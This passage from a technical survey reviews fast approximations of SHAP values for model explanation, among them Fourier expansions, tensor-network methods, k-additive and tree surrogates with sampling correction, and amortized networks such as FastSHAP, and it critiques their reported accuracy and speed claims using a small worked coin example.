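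Morales also states a theorem for real-valued features that keeping all frequencies up to R leaves an error of order R^(−p), where p measures the model's smoothness. The proof assumes that SHAP values change little when the model changes little in the mean-square sense. The assumption is false, because the value of the full coalition is the prediction at one point, and a narrow spike there can change that prediction a lot while barely changing the mean square. Bounding the largest change at any point instead requires p > n/2 and gives the weaker rate R^(n/2 − p).

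### The stroke experiment

Morales tested Fourier-SHAP on 4,795 patients, 229 of whom had had a stroke. A neural network predicted strokes from variables such as age, blood glucose, body mass index and smoking status, with continuous variables grouped into ranges. The third-order expansion had up to 300 single-feature, 4,000 pairwise and 2,000 three-way candidate terms, ranked mainly by their correlation with the network's output. The attributions divided the log-odds of a stroke among the features. The test patients were in eight age groups.

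For each age group, KernelSHAP took 475 to 623 seconds and 11.5 gigabytes of memory, while Fourier-SHAP took 1.4 to 3.2 milliseconds. Morales describes the saving as roughly eight orders of magnitude, but the reported times differ by factors of 180,000 to 450,000, or between five and six orders of magnitude. These times also appear to leave out the time needed to build the expansion, which Morales describes as pre-computed. Building it requires running the network on the training data, ranking thousands of terms and estimating their coefficients. This is done only once per model, so it adds little time per explanation when there are millions of them, but a great deal when there are a few hundred.

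The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Morales compared each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each age group with the KernelSHAP estimate and found similar rankings. But KernelSHAP is itself an approximation, and group averages can hide large errors for individual patients. The network used about ten features, which gives only about a thousand coalitions, so a comparison with exact values was feasible.

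In the three youngest groups (up to age 36), both methods ranked whether a patient had ever married as the most important feature. Morales attributes this to the near-perfect correlation between age and marriage at those ages. The independence assumption makes the problem worse because the expansion's averages include married children, on whom the network had little or no training data.

### Sparse expansions for binary features

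*Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) introduces FourierSHAP, an earlier method that avoids the independence assumption but requires binary features. It expands the model in products of ±1 features, known as the Walsh–Hadamard basis, and computes v(S) by averaging over background rows from the data. It therefore targets the marginal SHAP values for those rows even when the features are correlated. A categorical feature must be split into several binary ones, usually one per category.

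The equal-sharing rule no longer applies, because a term may not average to 0 over the background rows. But there is still a simple formula for one term and one background row. Let m be the number of the term's features whose values in the row differ from those in the input. Switching any one of these features flips the term's sign, so they are interchangeable and split the total change equally. If m is odd, the term changes from −Ψ(x) at the background row to Ψ(x) at the input, and each of the m features gets 2Ψ(x)/m. If m is even, the term has the same value at both, and each feature gets 0.

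In the coin model, the term x1x2 contributes 2 to feature 1 against the row (−1,1) and 0 against the other three rows. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the coefficient 6 gives 3, as before.

The computation grows with the number of features times the number of background rows times the number of terms. With 40 features, 100 rows and 10,000 terms, this is about 40 million simple operations per explanation, so the method depends on the model having a short expansion.

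Shallow decision trees have expansions with few terms. Each split at most doubles the combined number of terms in the two branches, so a tree of depth d has on the order of 4^d terms at most, or about 1,000 for depth five. A program can compute these terms directly from the tree, which makes the SHAP values exact. For neural networks, Gorji and colleagues rely on theoretical results showing that very wide networks favour low-order terms, a tendency known as spectral bias.

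If the model is a black box, the program must find the large coefficients without computing all 2^n of them. Sparse Walsh–Hadamard transforms such as *SPRIGHT* (2015) do this by evaluating the model on small, structured sets of inputs. On such a set, many terms become indistinguishable, and the evaluations give only a signed sum of their coefficients. In the coin model, for example, fixing x2 = 1 leaves 10x1 + 2, where 10 is the sum of the coefficients of x1 and x1x2. Fixing x2 = −1 leaves −2x1 − 2, where −2 is the first coefficient minus the second, so they are 4 and 6 respectively. If few coefficients are nonzero, most of these sums include at most one nonzero coefficient, and a few extra evaluations are enough to identify it.

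Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on three protein datasets and one on graphics-processor tuning, with 13 to 236 binary features. Computing the expansion of a black-box model took from about ten seconds to several minutes. After that, FourierSHAP was 10 to 10,000 times faster than a variance-reduced version of KernelSHAP. In three of four settings, it was more accurate than FastSHAP, a neural network trained to output SHAP values. As with the stroke data, the reference values were approximate, but here they came from running KernelSHAP with more and more samples until the results settled.

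The tests measured how well the expansion matched the model on uniformly random binary inputs. When the binary features encode categories, most such inputs are impossible, since they put an object in several categories at once or in none. A good match in these tests doesn't guarantee a good match on realistic inputs.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to longer inputs. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf et al., 2025) spreads the computation of a model's expansion over many sequences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses a sparse transform to find important interactions among about 1,000 input features of a language model, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20.

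### Low-rank models

Truncation fails if the important interactions involve many features. The product of 20 coins is a single term of order 20, so an expansion that stops at order 3 misses it entirely. But the product has only 20 factors with one feature each, and tensor networks take advantage of this kind of structure.

The coefficients of the coin model fit in a small table:

| | x2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
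| x1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each entry is the coefficient of the product of its row and column labels. With n features, the table has n dimensions and 2^n entries. A tensor network stores it as small arrays, linked in a chain, a tree or another shape, that multiply out to the full table. The size of the links, χ, determines how much the network can represent. In a chain or tree, each link must be at least as large as the rank of the table when the features are split in two at that link. The coin table has rank 2. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the product games behind QuadraSHAP have rank 1.

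With 20 features split into two groups of ten, the rank can be as high as 1,024. It is at most 12 if the model has only pairwise interactions, and 1 if the model is the product of 20 coins. A low-rank form can therefore represent some models that a truncated expansion cannot.

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, propose TN-SHAP, which first fits a tensor network to the model near the inputs of interest and then computes the network's exact SHAP values. The second step uses the same polynomial as the loaded coins of Van den Broeck and colleagues. In the network for the coin model, a known feature enters as the pair (1, 1) and a missing one as (0, 1), because a coin's average is 0. To explain feature 1, the program gives every other feature the mixture t × (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (t, 1 + t). The network is linear in each pair, so its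 output is the sum of t^|S| v(S) over all coalitions S of the other features. The difference between the outputs with feature 1 known and missing is

(4 + 10t)(1 + t) = 4 + 14t + 10t²

As before, each coefficient is the total of feature 1's marginal contributions to coalitions of one size, and summing the coefficients with their Shapley weights gives 7. The program recovers the coefficients by evaluating the network at n values of t and solving the same kind of linear system.

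This takes 2n evaluations of the network per feature, or 2n² for all features. For chains and trees, each evaluation takes time polynomial in χ. With 100 features, the total is 20,000 evaluations of a small network, with no further runs of the original model.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* proves that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape but takes polynomial time for chains. The feature distribution can also be a chain, so the features may depend on one another. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only with the square of log n. The paper also converts neural networks with binary weights into chains, in time about R^W times a polynomial, where W is the width and R bounds the threshold of each neuron. For W = 10 and R = 5, R^W is almost 10 million, while depth adds only a polynomial factor.

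### How accurate TN-SHAP is

Heidari and colleagues prove the same 2ε bound as Biccari and colleagues, where ε is now the largest gap between the fitted network and the model on any coalition. Users can't check ε without evaluating all 2^n coalitions. They can measure the fit on a sample of inputs, but a good average fit does not rule out a large error on a few coalitions.

The main tests used small neural networks with 8 to 10 features, so that exact values were available. On the ten-feature diabetes dataset, Heidari and colleagues compared TN-SHAP with KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that also estimates interactions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of attributions are proportional.

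| Method | Cosine similarity to exact SHAP values | Mean squared error (× 10^-4) | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TN-SHAP | 0.994 | 4.8 | 2.8 ms, or 68.2 ms with a share of the fitting time |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 evaluations | 0.990 | 7.9 | 87.5 ms |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 evaluations | 0.980 | 15.4 | 635 ms |

TN-SHAP is 31 times faster than the quicker version of KernelSHAP-IQ if fitting time is excluded, but only 1.3 times faster if it is included. The last row is also strange because the regression with 1,000 evaluations was less accurate than the one with 100. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so 1,000 evaluations should give a nearly exact result. The baseline may have been misconfigured or may have estimated a slightly different game. The comparison is therefore better evidence that TN-SHAP is accurate on small problems than that it beats regression.

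Another experiment fitted networks of different ranks to a known model of rank 16. The rank-3 network explained 80% of the variance of the model's output but 96% of the variance of its SHAP values. The rank-5 network explained 99.8% of the variance of the SHAP values. One would expect the SHAP values to be approximated better than the output, because the equal-sharing formula divides each term by its order and so reduces the effect of errors in high-order terms.

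Heidari and colleagues also tested TN-SHAP on synthetic functions of 50 and 100 features, where only 10% of the features mattered. With ten model evaluations per feature, it identified between 64% and 98% of the important features, depending on the function. They did not report errors in the SHAP values. They warn that the method can work poorly when the model changes abruptly near the input, and that the quality of the fit depends on how the features are ordered along the chain or grouped in the tree. Their own tests used random arrangements.

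When the input is a graph, its structure can determine the arrangement. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules with a network of the same shape as the molecule, using one array per atom and one link per bond. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that when a cut separates the features into two groups, the product of the sizes of the severed links must be at least the rank across that cut. Cutting a ring in two severs two links but cutting a chain severs only one, so a ring with links of size 8 can need links of size 64 when rewritten as a chain. On small molecules, the attributions reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact values with as few as 50 model evaluations. However, cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so attributions that were all twice the exact values would still score 1.

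## Fitted surrogate games and their correction by sampling

A surrogate can also replace the game for a single prediction instead of the whole model. The program evaluates the game on some coalitions, fits a simple function of the coalition to the results, and computes that function's exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP does this with an additive game. More flexible surrogates can represent interactions but need more evaluations to fit, and any part of the game they don't fit can distort the SHAP values. Further sampling can estimate this error and correct for it.

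### Games with limited interactions

A k-additive game has no interactions among more than k features, so a 1-additive game is additive. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026) use k-additive games as surrogates in their method SVAkADD, described in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*.

They measure interactions with the Shapley interaction index. For two features i and j, it is a weighted average of

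v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the coalitions S that contain neither. In the coin game, this is 12 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 6 for features 1 and 2, whether or not S contains feature 3. It is 0 for the other two pairs, and there is no three-way interaction, so the coin game is 2-additive. For a single feature, the index is the Shapley value itself. The parameters of a fitted k-additive game therefore include its SHAP values, and no further computation is necessary.

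Limiting the interaction order greatly reduces the number of parameters.

| Features | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 105 | 469 | 16,384 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 167 million | about 10^301 |

SVAkADD minimises the weighted sum of squared gaps between the game and the surrogate, using the same weights as KernelSHAP up to a constant factor. It also requires the surrogate's attributions to add up to the right total. For the coins, the best fit with k = 1 is again the additive game with amounts 7, 5 and 0. With k = 2, the surrogate gives 4 to feature 1, 2 to feature 2 and 6 to the pair, and matches the game on every coalition.

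Both fits give the exact SHAP values because they use all the coalitions. They differ when the program evaluates only some. If the surrogate must match the game on the empty and full coalitions, two more coalitions can determine the fit with k = 1, but the resulting SHAP values may be wrong. For example, using {1} and {2} gives the incorrect values 4, 2 and 6. The fit with k = 2 needs five of the remaining six coalitions, and it then gives the exact values.

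### Why the fit is exact on all coalitions

Pelegrina and colleagues prove that the fit returns the exact Shapley values for k = 1, 2 and 3 once the program has evaluated every coalition, even if the game is far from k-additive. They conjecture the same for larger k, and a short argument proves it for every k.

The residual is the game minus the fitted surrogate. Because the fit minimizes the weighted squared gaps, the weighted sum of the residual times any adjustment of the surrogate that preserves its total must be 0. One such adjustment adds n − 1 to feature i's amount and subtracts 1 from every other feature's. This changes the value of a coalition S by n − |S| if S contains i and by −|S| if it does not. These are the numbers c_i(S) in the closed formula for the Shapley value from the section on regression, so the weighted sum in that formula is 0 for the residual. The equal share is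 also 0 because the surrogate has the right total. All the residual's Shapley values are therefore 0, and by additivity the surrogate and the game have the same Shapley values. The argument requires only that the family of surrogates include all additive games.

Fitting to only a sample of coalitions no longer guarantees exact values. SVAkADD draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and then applies the weights again in the fit, so very small and very large coalitions count too much until every coalition has been sampled. *PolySHAP* (2026), which adds chosen interactions to KernelSHAP's regression, avoids this by dividing each coalition's weight by the probability of drawing it.

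Pelegrina and colleagues tested SVAkADD on games with 9 to 14 players, some of which divided a model's accuracy or the correlation among features instead of a prediction. The error usually fell faster with k = 3 or 4 than with k = 1 or 2. With k = 3, SVAkADD was less accurate than some competitors at small budgets but more accurate at larger ones, by a considerable margin on the two games that explained single predictions. On two other datasets, KernelSHAP was more accurate until SVAkADD caught up at larger budgets. These tests provide little evidence about larger models, because with 100 features a fit with k = 3 needs more than 166,000 evaluations.

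Pelegrina and colleagues suggest choosing k by fitting surrogates with increasing k to the same coalitions until the fit no longer improves much. However, a surrogate with a larger k always fits the sampled coalitions at least as well, even when its extra terms only fit noise. Checking the surrogates on coalitions left out of the fit would be safer.

### Finding a few important interactions

Most of the possible interactions in a large model may be negligible. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, exploits this by searching for the few that matter. It writes the game as a sum of products of signs, where a feature's sign is −1 if it is known and +1 if it is missing. With s1 and s2 as the signs of the first two features, the coin game is

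v(S) = 4.5 − 3.5 s1 − 2.5 s2 + 1.5 s1s2

The rule that Gorji and colleagues use for a single background row gives the Shapley values. A term with an even number of features contributes nothing. A term with an odd number contributes −2 times its coefficient, divided by the number of features in the term, to each of its features. The resulting values are 7 for feature 1 and 5 for feature 2.

Like FourierSHAP, SPEX finds the large coefficients with a sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform, but it applies the transform over coalitions instead of inputs. To identify the term behind one of the transform's sums, SPEX toggles some features in every coalition of a set. If the sum changes sign, the term contains an odd number of the toggled features. Working out which features the term contains from several such tests is a decoding problem, like locating a few wrong bits in a message. With 100 features, there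 are about 79 million possible interactions of up to five features, and SPEX needs about 20,000 evaluations. Kang and colleagues report that the original transform failed on all their problems until they modified it, and they leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

Even 20,000 runs of a large language model for one explanation can be too expensive. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten by using the tendency of important interactions in language models to be hierarchical. If a group of features interacts strongly, the smaller groups left after removing one feature usually do too. In tests on sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also among the most important interactions.

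Gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, learn such hierarchies well. Each split must usually reduce the error by itself, so a tree easily finds the interaction between features 1 and 2 if feature 1 also matters alone. But if a coalition is worth 1 when it contains exactly one of two features and 0 otherwise, splitting random coalitions on either feature leaves an average value of 1/2 on both sides, so the first split does not reduce the error. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do poorly on sparse interactions without a hierarchy.

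ProxySPEX evaluates the model on random coalitions, fits the trees, and converts them into sign products with the algorithm of Gorji and colleagues. It then keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the evaluated coalitions. In two of the tests, about 200 coefficients were enough.

Butler and colleagues measured how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on new random coalitions. On inputs with up to 512 words, ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better on this measure than a sparse linear model. But a good score does not guarantee accurate SHAP values. In a text of 300 words, almost every random coalition contains between 124 and 176 words, but coalitions of those sizes carry only about 18% of the weight in the Shapley formula, so the surrogate has to extrapolate to the other sizes. This may partly explain why, in a result cited by Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX was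 more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature and less accurate beyond that.

### Reading Shapley values off a tree

Converting a tree into sign products can be slow because a tree of depth d can have on the order of 4^d of them. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It extends the version of TreeSHAP that uses background data and computes the attributions directly from the leaves.

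The inputs of a surrogate tree are n yes-or-no answers that state whether each feature is known. A coalition reaches a given leaf if it contains all of a set R of features and none of a set L. The tree is therefore a sum of simple games, one per leaf, and by additivity its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. If R has r members, L has l members and the leaf's value is c, then

- each feature in R gets c × (r − 1)! l! / (r + l)!
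- each feature in L gets −c × r! (l − 1)! / (r + l)!

A feature in R adds the leaf's value when it joins after the rest of R and before all of L, which happens in (r − 1)! l! of the (r + l)! orderings of these features. A feature in L removes that value when it joins after all of R and before the rest of L.

A tree that splits on features 1 and 2 can represent the coin game exactly:

| Leaf | Value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
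|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only feature 1 known | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Only feature 2 known | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7 | 5 |

ProxySHAP extends this calculation to interactions. It was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than the conversion to sign products, except with some very shallow trees.

### Correcting the surrogate

Shapley values are additive, so for any surrogate f

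φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f)

The first term on the right is exact and cheap to compute. The second is the Shapley value of the residual, which the program can estimate by sampling. Witter and colleagues call their version Regression MSR, after the maximum sample reuse of *Data Banzhaf*. After drawing M coalitions, each with probability D(S), the estimate is

φ̃_i = φ_i(f) + (1/M) × the sum, over the sampled coalitions S, of a_i(S) × [v(S) − f(S)] / D(S)

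Here a_i(S) is the Shapley weight with which v(S) enters φ_i, positive if S contains i and negative if it does not.

This removes the surrogate's bias. On average over the draws, D(S) cancels and the correction equals the sum of a_i(S) × [v(S) − f(S)] over all coalitions, which is φ_i(v) − φ_i(f). Adding φ_i(f) gives φ_i(v), however poorly the surrogate fits v.

The quality of the surrogate determines the noise instead, because the variance of φ̃_i is at most

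(1/M) × the sum, over all coalitions S, of a_i(S)² × [v(S) − f(S)]² / D(S)

If the surrogate is exact, there is no noise. If f is 0 everywhere, the formula is plain sampling.

Suppose a surrogate for the coin game captures only 4 of the 6 points of interaction. Its SHAP values are 6, 4 and 0, and its total is 10 instead of 12. The residual is 2 for {1,2} and for the full coalition, and 0 for all others. The value of the full coalition is already known, and its residual adds 2/3 to every feature's SHAP value. The program then draws one of the six coalitions of one or two features at random. If it draws {1,2}, the correction adds a further 2, 2 and −4 to the three features. Otherwise it adds nothing more.

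| Draw | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, one time in six | 8.67 | 6.67 | −3.33 |
| Any other coalition | 6.67 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The expected squared error is 3.3/M, compared with 158/M for unbiased KernelSHAP, which uses no surrogate. If the surrogate had learned 5 of the 6 points, the residuals would be half as large and the error would fall by a factor of four, to 0.83/M.

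### Fitting and correcting on different coalitions

The proof that the correction is unbiased requires a surrogate that does not depend on the coalitions used to correct it. Otherwise, the correction can be too small. In an extreme case, a deep tree fits every sampled value exactly, so the sampled residuals and the correction are all 0, even if the tree is wrong about every other coalition.

Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the sampled coalitions into ten parts and fit ten surrogates, each on nine parts. They correct each surrogate with the part left out of its fit and average the ten results, so every coalition is used for both fitting and correction. In their tests, fitting and correcting a surrogate with the same coalitions was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster than cross-fitting, but the typical error for tree surrogates was 1.8 times as large.

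A linear surrogate fitted by the weighted regression of Leverage SHAP doesn't need a correction. The reason k-additive fits are exact also applies to the sampled coalitions, so the estimated Shapley values of the residual are always 0. Without cross-fitting, Regression MSR with a linear surrogate is therefore identical to Leverage SHAP.

Witter and colleagues prove that, with n features and g parts, g²n/(εδ) evaluations are enough to keep the squared length of the error vector below ε times a weighted sum of squared residuals, with probability 1 − δ. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 80,000 evaluations with two parts and two million with ten. The factor g² arises because the proof bounds each part separately, so the theorem requires fewer evaluations with fewer parts, even though the experiments used ten. As with Leverage SHAP, users cannot compute the bound for a large model.

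Witter and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature. The table gives the relative squared error, which Musco and Witter also used, averaged over all eight datasets and separately for three of them.

| Method | Eight datasets | Adult | NHANES | Real Estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library's permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 0.00426 | 2.7 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-8 |
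| Library's KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 0.00157 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 2.3 × 10^-8 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 0.00054 | 9.3 × 10^-6 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |
| Linear surrogate with correction | 0.00054 | 0.00083 | 8.4 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-8 |
| Tree surrogate with correction | 0.00014 | 0.00002 | 3.3 × 10^-8 | 2.0 × 10^-8 |

On average, the corrected trees had less than a third of Leverage SHAP's error. The improvement was 280-fold on NHANES, but the explained model there was a random forest, which other trees can approximate easily. On Adult, where the model was a neural network, the error fell 31-fold. The trees did not help on Real Estate, where all the methods were almost exact. With few evaluations, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP was more accurate.

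### The ProxySHAP benchmark

ProxySHAP uses the same correction, but Thies and colleagues apply it selectively because they mainly estimate interactions. Their bound on the correction's variance grows with log n for single features but with n^(k−1) for interactions of k features, where the noise it adds can outweigh the bias it removes. In their tests, correcting pairwise interactions with 35,000 evaluations improved the estimates in games with up to 90 players. Correcting three-way interactions made the estimates worse in games with more than 30 players, even with many evaluations. They recommend correcting interactions mainly in games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than n^(k−1).

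ProxySHAP fits its surrogate and corrects it on the same coalitions. Thies and colleagues found that splitting the coalitions into two separate sets increased the error. This is consistent with the advantage of cross-fitting, because a single split leaves fewer coalitions for each step, while cross-fitting eventually uses all of them for both.

The benchmark covers 54 datasets, with 30 explained predictions for each. The reference values came from three sources:

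| Players | Datasets | Explained model | Source of the exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 25 | 28 | Neural networks for tables, images and text | Evaluation of every coalition |
| 25 and 35 | 2 | Graph neural networks for molecules | An exact algorithm for such networks |
| 30 to 1,776 | 24 | Gradient-boosted trees | The leaf formula, with 50 background rows |

Thies and colleagues also used two synthetic games with 70 and 90 players, built from a few known interactions so that the exact values were available.

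In tests on pairwise and three-way interactions, ProxySHAP had a lower error in most settings than both ProxySPEX, previously the best method at small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best at large ones. The difference was often orders of magnitude. The main exceptions were pairwise interactions in games with about 30 players, where KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes more accurate at large budgets. A linear surrogate with interaction terms was competitive in some smaller games, but it has too many terms to be practical for larger ones.

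Thies and colleagues left out the correction for the three datasets with more than 1,000 features (1,024, 1,617 and 1,776), where it would have given a nonzero estimate to every pair of features, up to 1.6 million in all. On these datasets, ProxySHAP was significantly more accurate at every budget with 2,000 trees of depth three than with the default 100 trees of depth six. With the new settings, it was also faster and more accurate than ProxySPEX, which did not benefit from them.

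Thies and colleagues acknowledge that a tree surrogate may have an advantage when the explained model is also made of trees, as it was for all three of these datasets. ProxySHAP kept its lead on the neural networks, but the largest neural-network game with exact reference values had only 35 players. The games for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, had 60 to 72 players and no exact values, so Thies and colleagues measured how quickly the output changed as they added or removed the features that the explanation ranked highest. ProxySHAP without the correction did best on this test, and the correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

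## Networks trained to output SHAP values, and other variational methods

The methods in the last section fit a new surrogate for every prediction. A neural network can instead be trained once to output SHAP values for any input. Training such a network is a variational method, which obtains a quantity by minimising an objective over a chosen family of functions or distributions.

Papers on Shapley values also use "variational" for two other approaches. One aims to estimate v(S) better by using generative models to learn how missing features are distributed. The other, energy-based cooperative games, fits a probability distribution over coalitions and derives an attribution from it that differs from the Shapley value.

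### FastSHAP

KernelSHAP solves one weighted regression per input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, average the regression objective over all inputs and train a network to minimise the result:

L = the average, over inputs x and coalitions S, of [ v_x(S) − v_x(∅) − (the sum of g_i(x) over the members of S) ]²

Here v_x is the game for input x and g_i(x) is the network's attribution for feature i. The coalitions follow KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities. For a classifier, the average also runs over the classes. Training repeats four steps:

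1. Draw a training input and a coalition.
2. Run the network on the complete input, and add the same amount to each of its n outputs so that they reach the right total.
3. Evaluate the coalition and square the gap between its value and the sum of its members' attributions.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared gap.

Training the network does not require known SHAP values. A few coalitions are not enough to determine the attributions for one input, but similar inputs have similar SHAP values, so the network can combine information across inputs. In their tests on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions per input and paired each with its complement to reduce noise.

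After training, an explanation takes one run of the network. On three datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and permutation sampling with reversed orderings needed 200 to 500. The times for images show when the training pays off:

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
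| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |
| Images after which FastSHAP is cheaper | about 1,530 | about 135 |

The exact SHAP values for these images are unknown, so Jethani and colleagues removed the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. FastSHAP did best. When they instead added the top regions to an empty image, KernelSHAP with the same value function did better than FastSHAP. Both tests measure the ranking of the regions, not the size of their attributions.

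### Optimisation error and error on new inputs

Jethani and colleagues prove that the global minimum of the objective gives exact SHAP values for almost every input from the data distribution, given enough training data and a flexible enough network. Training in practice falls short of this.

Optimisation error occurs when the training loss stays above its minimum, which can happen because training stops too early or the network is too simple. In the coin model, the exact SHAP values are 4x1 + 3x1x2, 2x2 + 3x1x2 and 0. A network that can only add up multiples of the features cannot represent x1x2. After its outputs are adjusted to sum to the right total, the best such network returns 6, 4 and 2 for the input (1,1,1) instead of 7, 5 and 0, and more training would not help.

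Error on new inputs can be large even when the training loss is at its minimum. Suppose the first two coins are never both −1 in the training data. A network in which each output is a constant plus multiples of x1 and x2 can then match the exact SHAP values on every training input. For (−1,−1,1), this network returns −5, −3 and 8 after adjustment, while the exact values are −1, 1 and 0. The adjusted outputs add up to the correct total of 0, but the irrelevant third coin has the largest attribution.

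### ViT Shapley

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, measure attribution error by the gap between the loss and its minimum. Their method, ViT Shapley, applies the FastSHAP objective to image classifiers that divide a picture into 196 patches. It removes a patch by blocking the classifier's attention to it, after fine-tuning the classifier on pictures with randomly missing patches. They prove that

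average length of the error vector ≤ √( 2H_{n−1} × (L − L*) )

where L* is the loss of the exact SHAP values and H_{n−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1). For 196 patches, 2H_{n−1} is 11.7.

For a single input, the squared error is exactly 2H_{n−1} times the excess loss. This follows from the identity AᵀA = P/n, which Musco and Witter also use for Leverage SHAP. In the coin model, n = 3, so the factor is 2H_2 = 3. The attributions 6, 4 and 2 have a loss of 8 and the exact values have a loss of 6, so the excess loss is 2. The squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which is 3 × 2.

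However, L* is unknown, because computing it requires the exact SHAP values. It is zero only for additive games, so for other games replacing it with 0 gives a valid but loose bound. For the coins, this bound is √(3 × 8) = 4.9 instead of the true 2.4. Covert and colleagues consider the bound unappealing as a measure of accuracy and use the loss only to compare networks. On the ImageNette pictures, their six candidate networks had validation losses between 4.309 and 4.332. These losses can be used to pick the best network but not to measure how far it is from L*.

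ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations per picture. It was trained for 100 passes over 9,469 pictures, with 32 coalitions per picture in each pass. That is about 30 million evaluations, enough for only about 250 KernelSHAP explanations of that quality. Training took 19 hours on two GPUs.

### Training on noisy estimates

A network can also learn from inputs paired with estimates of their SHAP values. The estimates may be very inaccurate. For example, if each comes from a single random ordering of the coins, the target for feature 1 is either 4 or 10, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the exact value, 7.

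*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in SimSHAP. For each training input, SimSHAP samples coalitions, computes the unbiased KernelSHAP estimate, and trains the network to minimise the squared distance to that estimate. The paper shows that FastSHAP and SimSHAP both fit a network to Shapley values but measure distance differently. When the outputs sum to the correct total, the two average losses differ only by a constant factor and a constant term.

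SimSHAP and FastSHAP still differ in noise. With one draw per input, SimSHAP's targets for the coin game have an expected squared error of 158, the same as unbiased KernelSHAP. A FastSHAP update uses the gap between v(S) and the sum of the network's attributions over S, which amounts to subtracting the additive game that the current attributions define. Once the network is accurate, this subtraction reduces the expected squared error from 158 to 36.

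*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any unbiased estimator and separates the effects of bias and variance in the training estimates. If B is the average squared bias and E is the excess of the training loss over its minimum, the network's average squared error is at most (√E + √B)². Better training reduces E to zero but does not change B. For example, a network trained on the truncated orderings described earlier would learn their biased averages of 10, 3.33 and −3.33 instead of 10, 5 and −5. Variance only slows training. For a linear network, Covert and colleagues prove that the excess loss after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T, with a constant that grows with the variance.

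Their experiments support the distinction. Networks trained on KernelSHAP or permutation sampling estimates worked well, while one trained on SGD-Shapley, which has substantial bias, did poorly. With 196 image patches, the networks were as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 evaluations, although the training estimates used about a tenth as many. Another test gave both approaches the same amount of computation per image, which allowed 2,440 evaluations for KernelSHAP and 2,257 plus training for the network. The network was more accurate for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. FastSHAP had similar accuracy with equal computation.

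Covert and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy estimates can cause training to fail. They also found no way to tell in advance how many evaluations are needed to reach a desired accuracy.

### Predictors that sum their own attributions

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a network that needs no separate explainer. It outputs one attribution per feature, and its prediction is the sum of these attributions. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus β times the FastSHAP objective, where v(S) is the same network's prediction with the features outside S set to a baseline.

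The FastSHAP penalty can fall because the attributions move closer to the predictor's SHAP values, or because the predictor loses some of its interactions, which lowers L*. Losing interactions could make the predictor worse, but Alkhatib and colleagues found little change in predictive performance until they increased β about 200-fold. Larger values of β made the attributions more accurate.

On 25 tabular datasets, the best version used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection between units. It had the best average rank for prediction, though its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Its attributions were significantly closer to converged KernelSHAP estimates than those of a FastSHAP network trained on the same predictor. Attribution quality varied by dataset, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 on one particle-physics dataset and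 0.47 on MC1.

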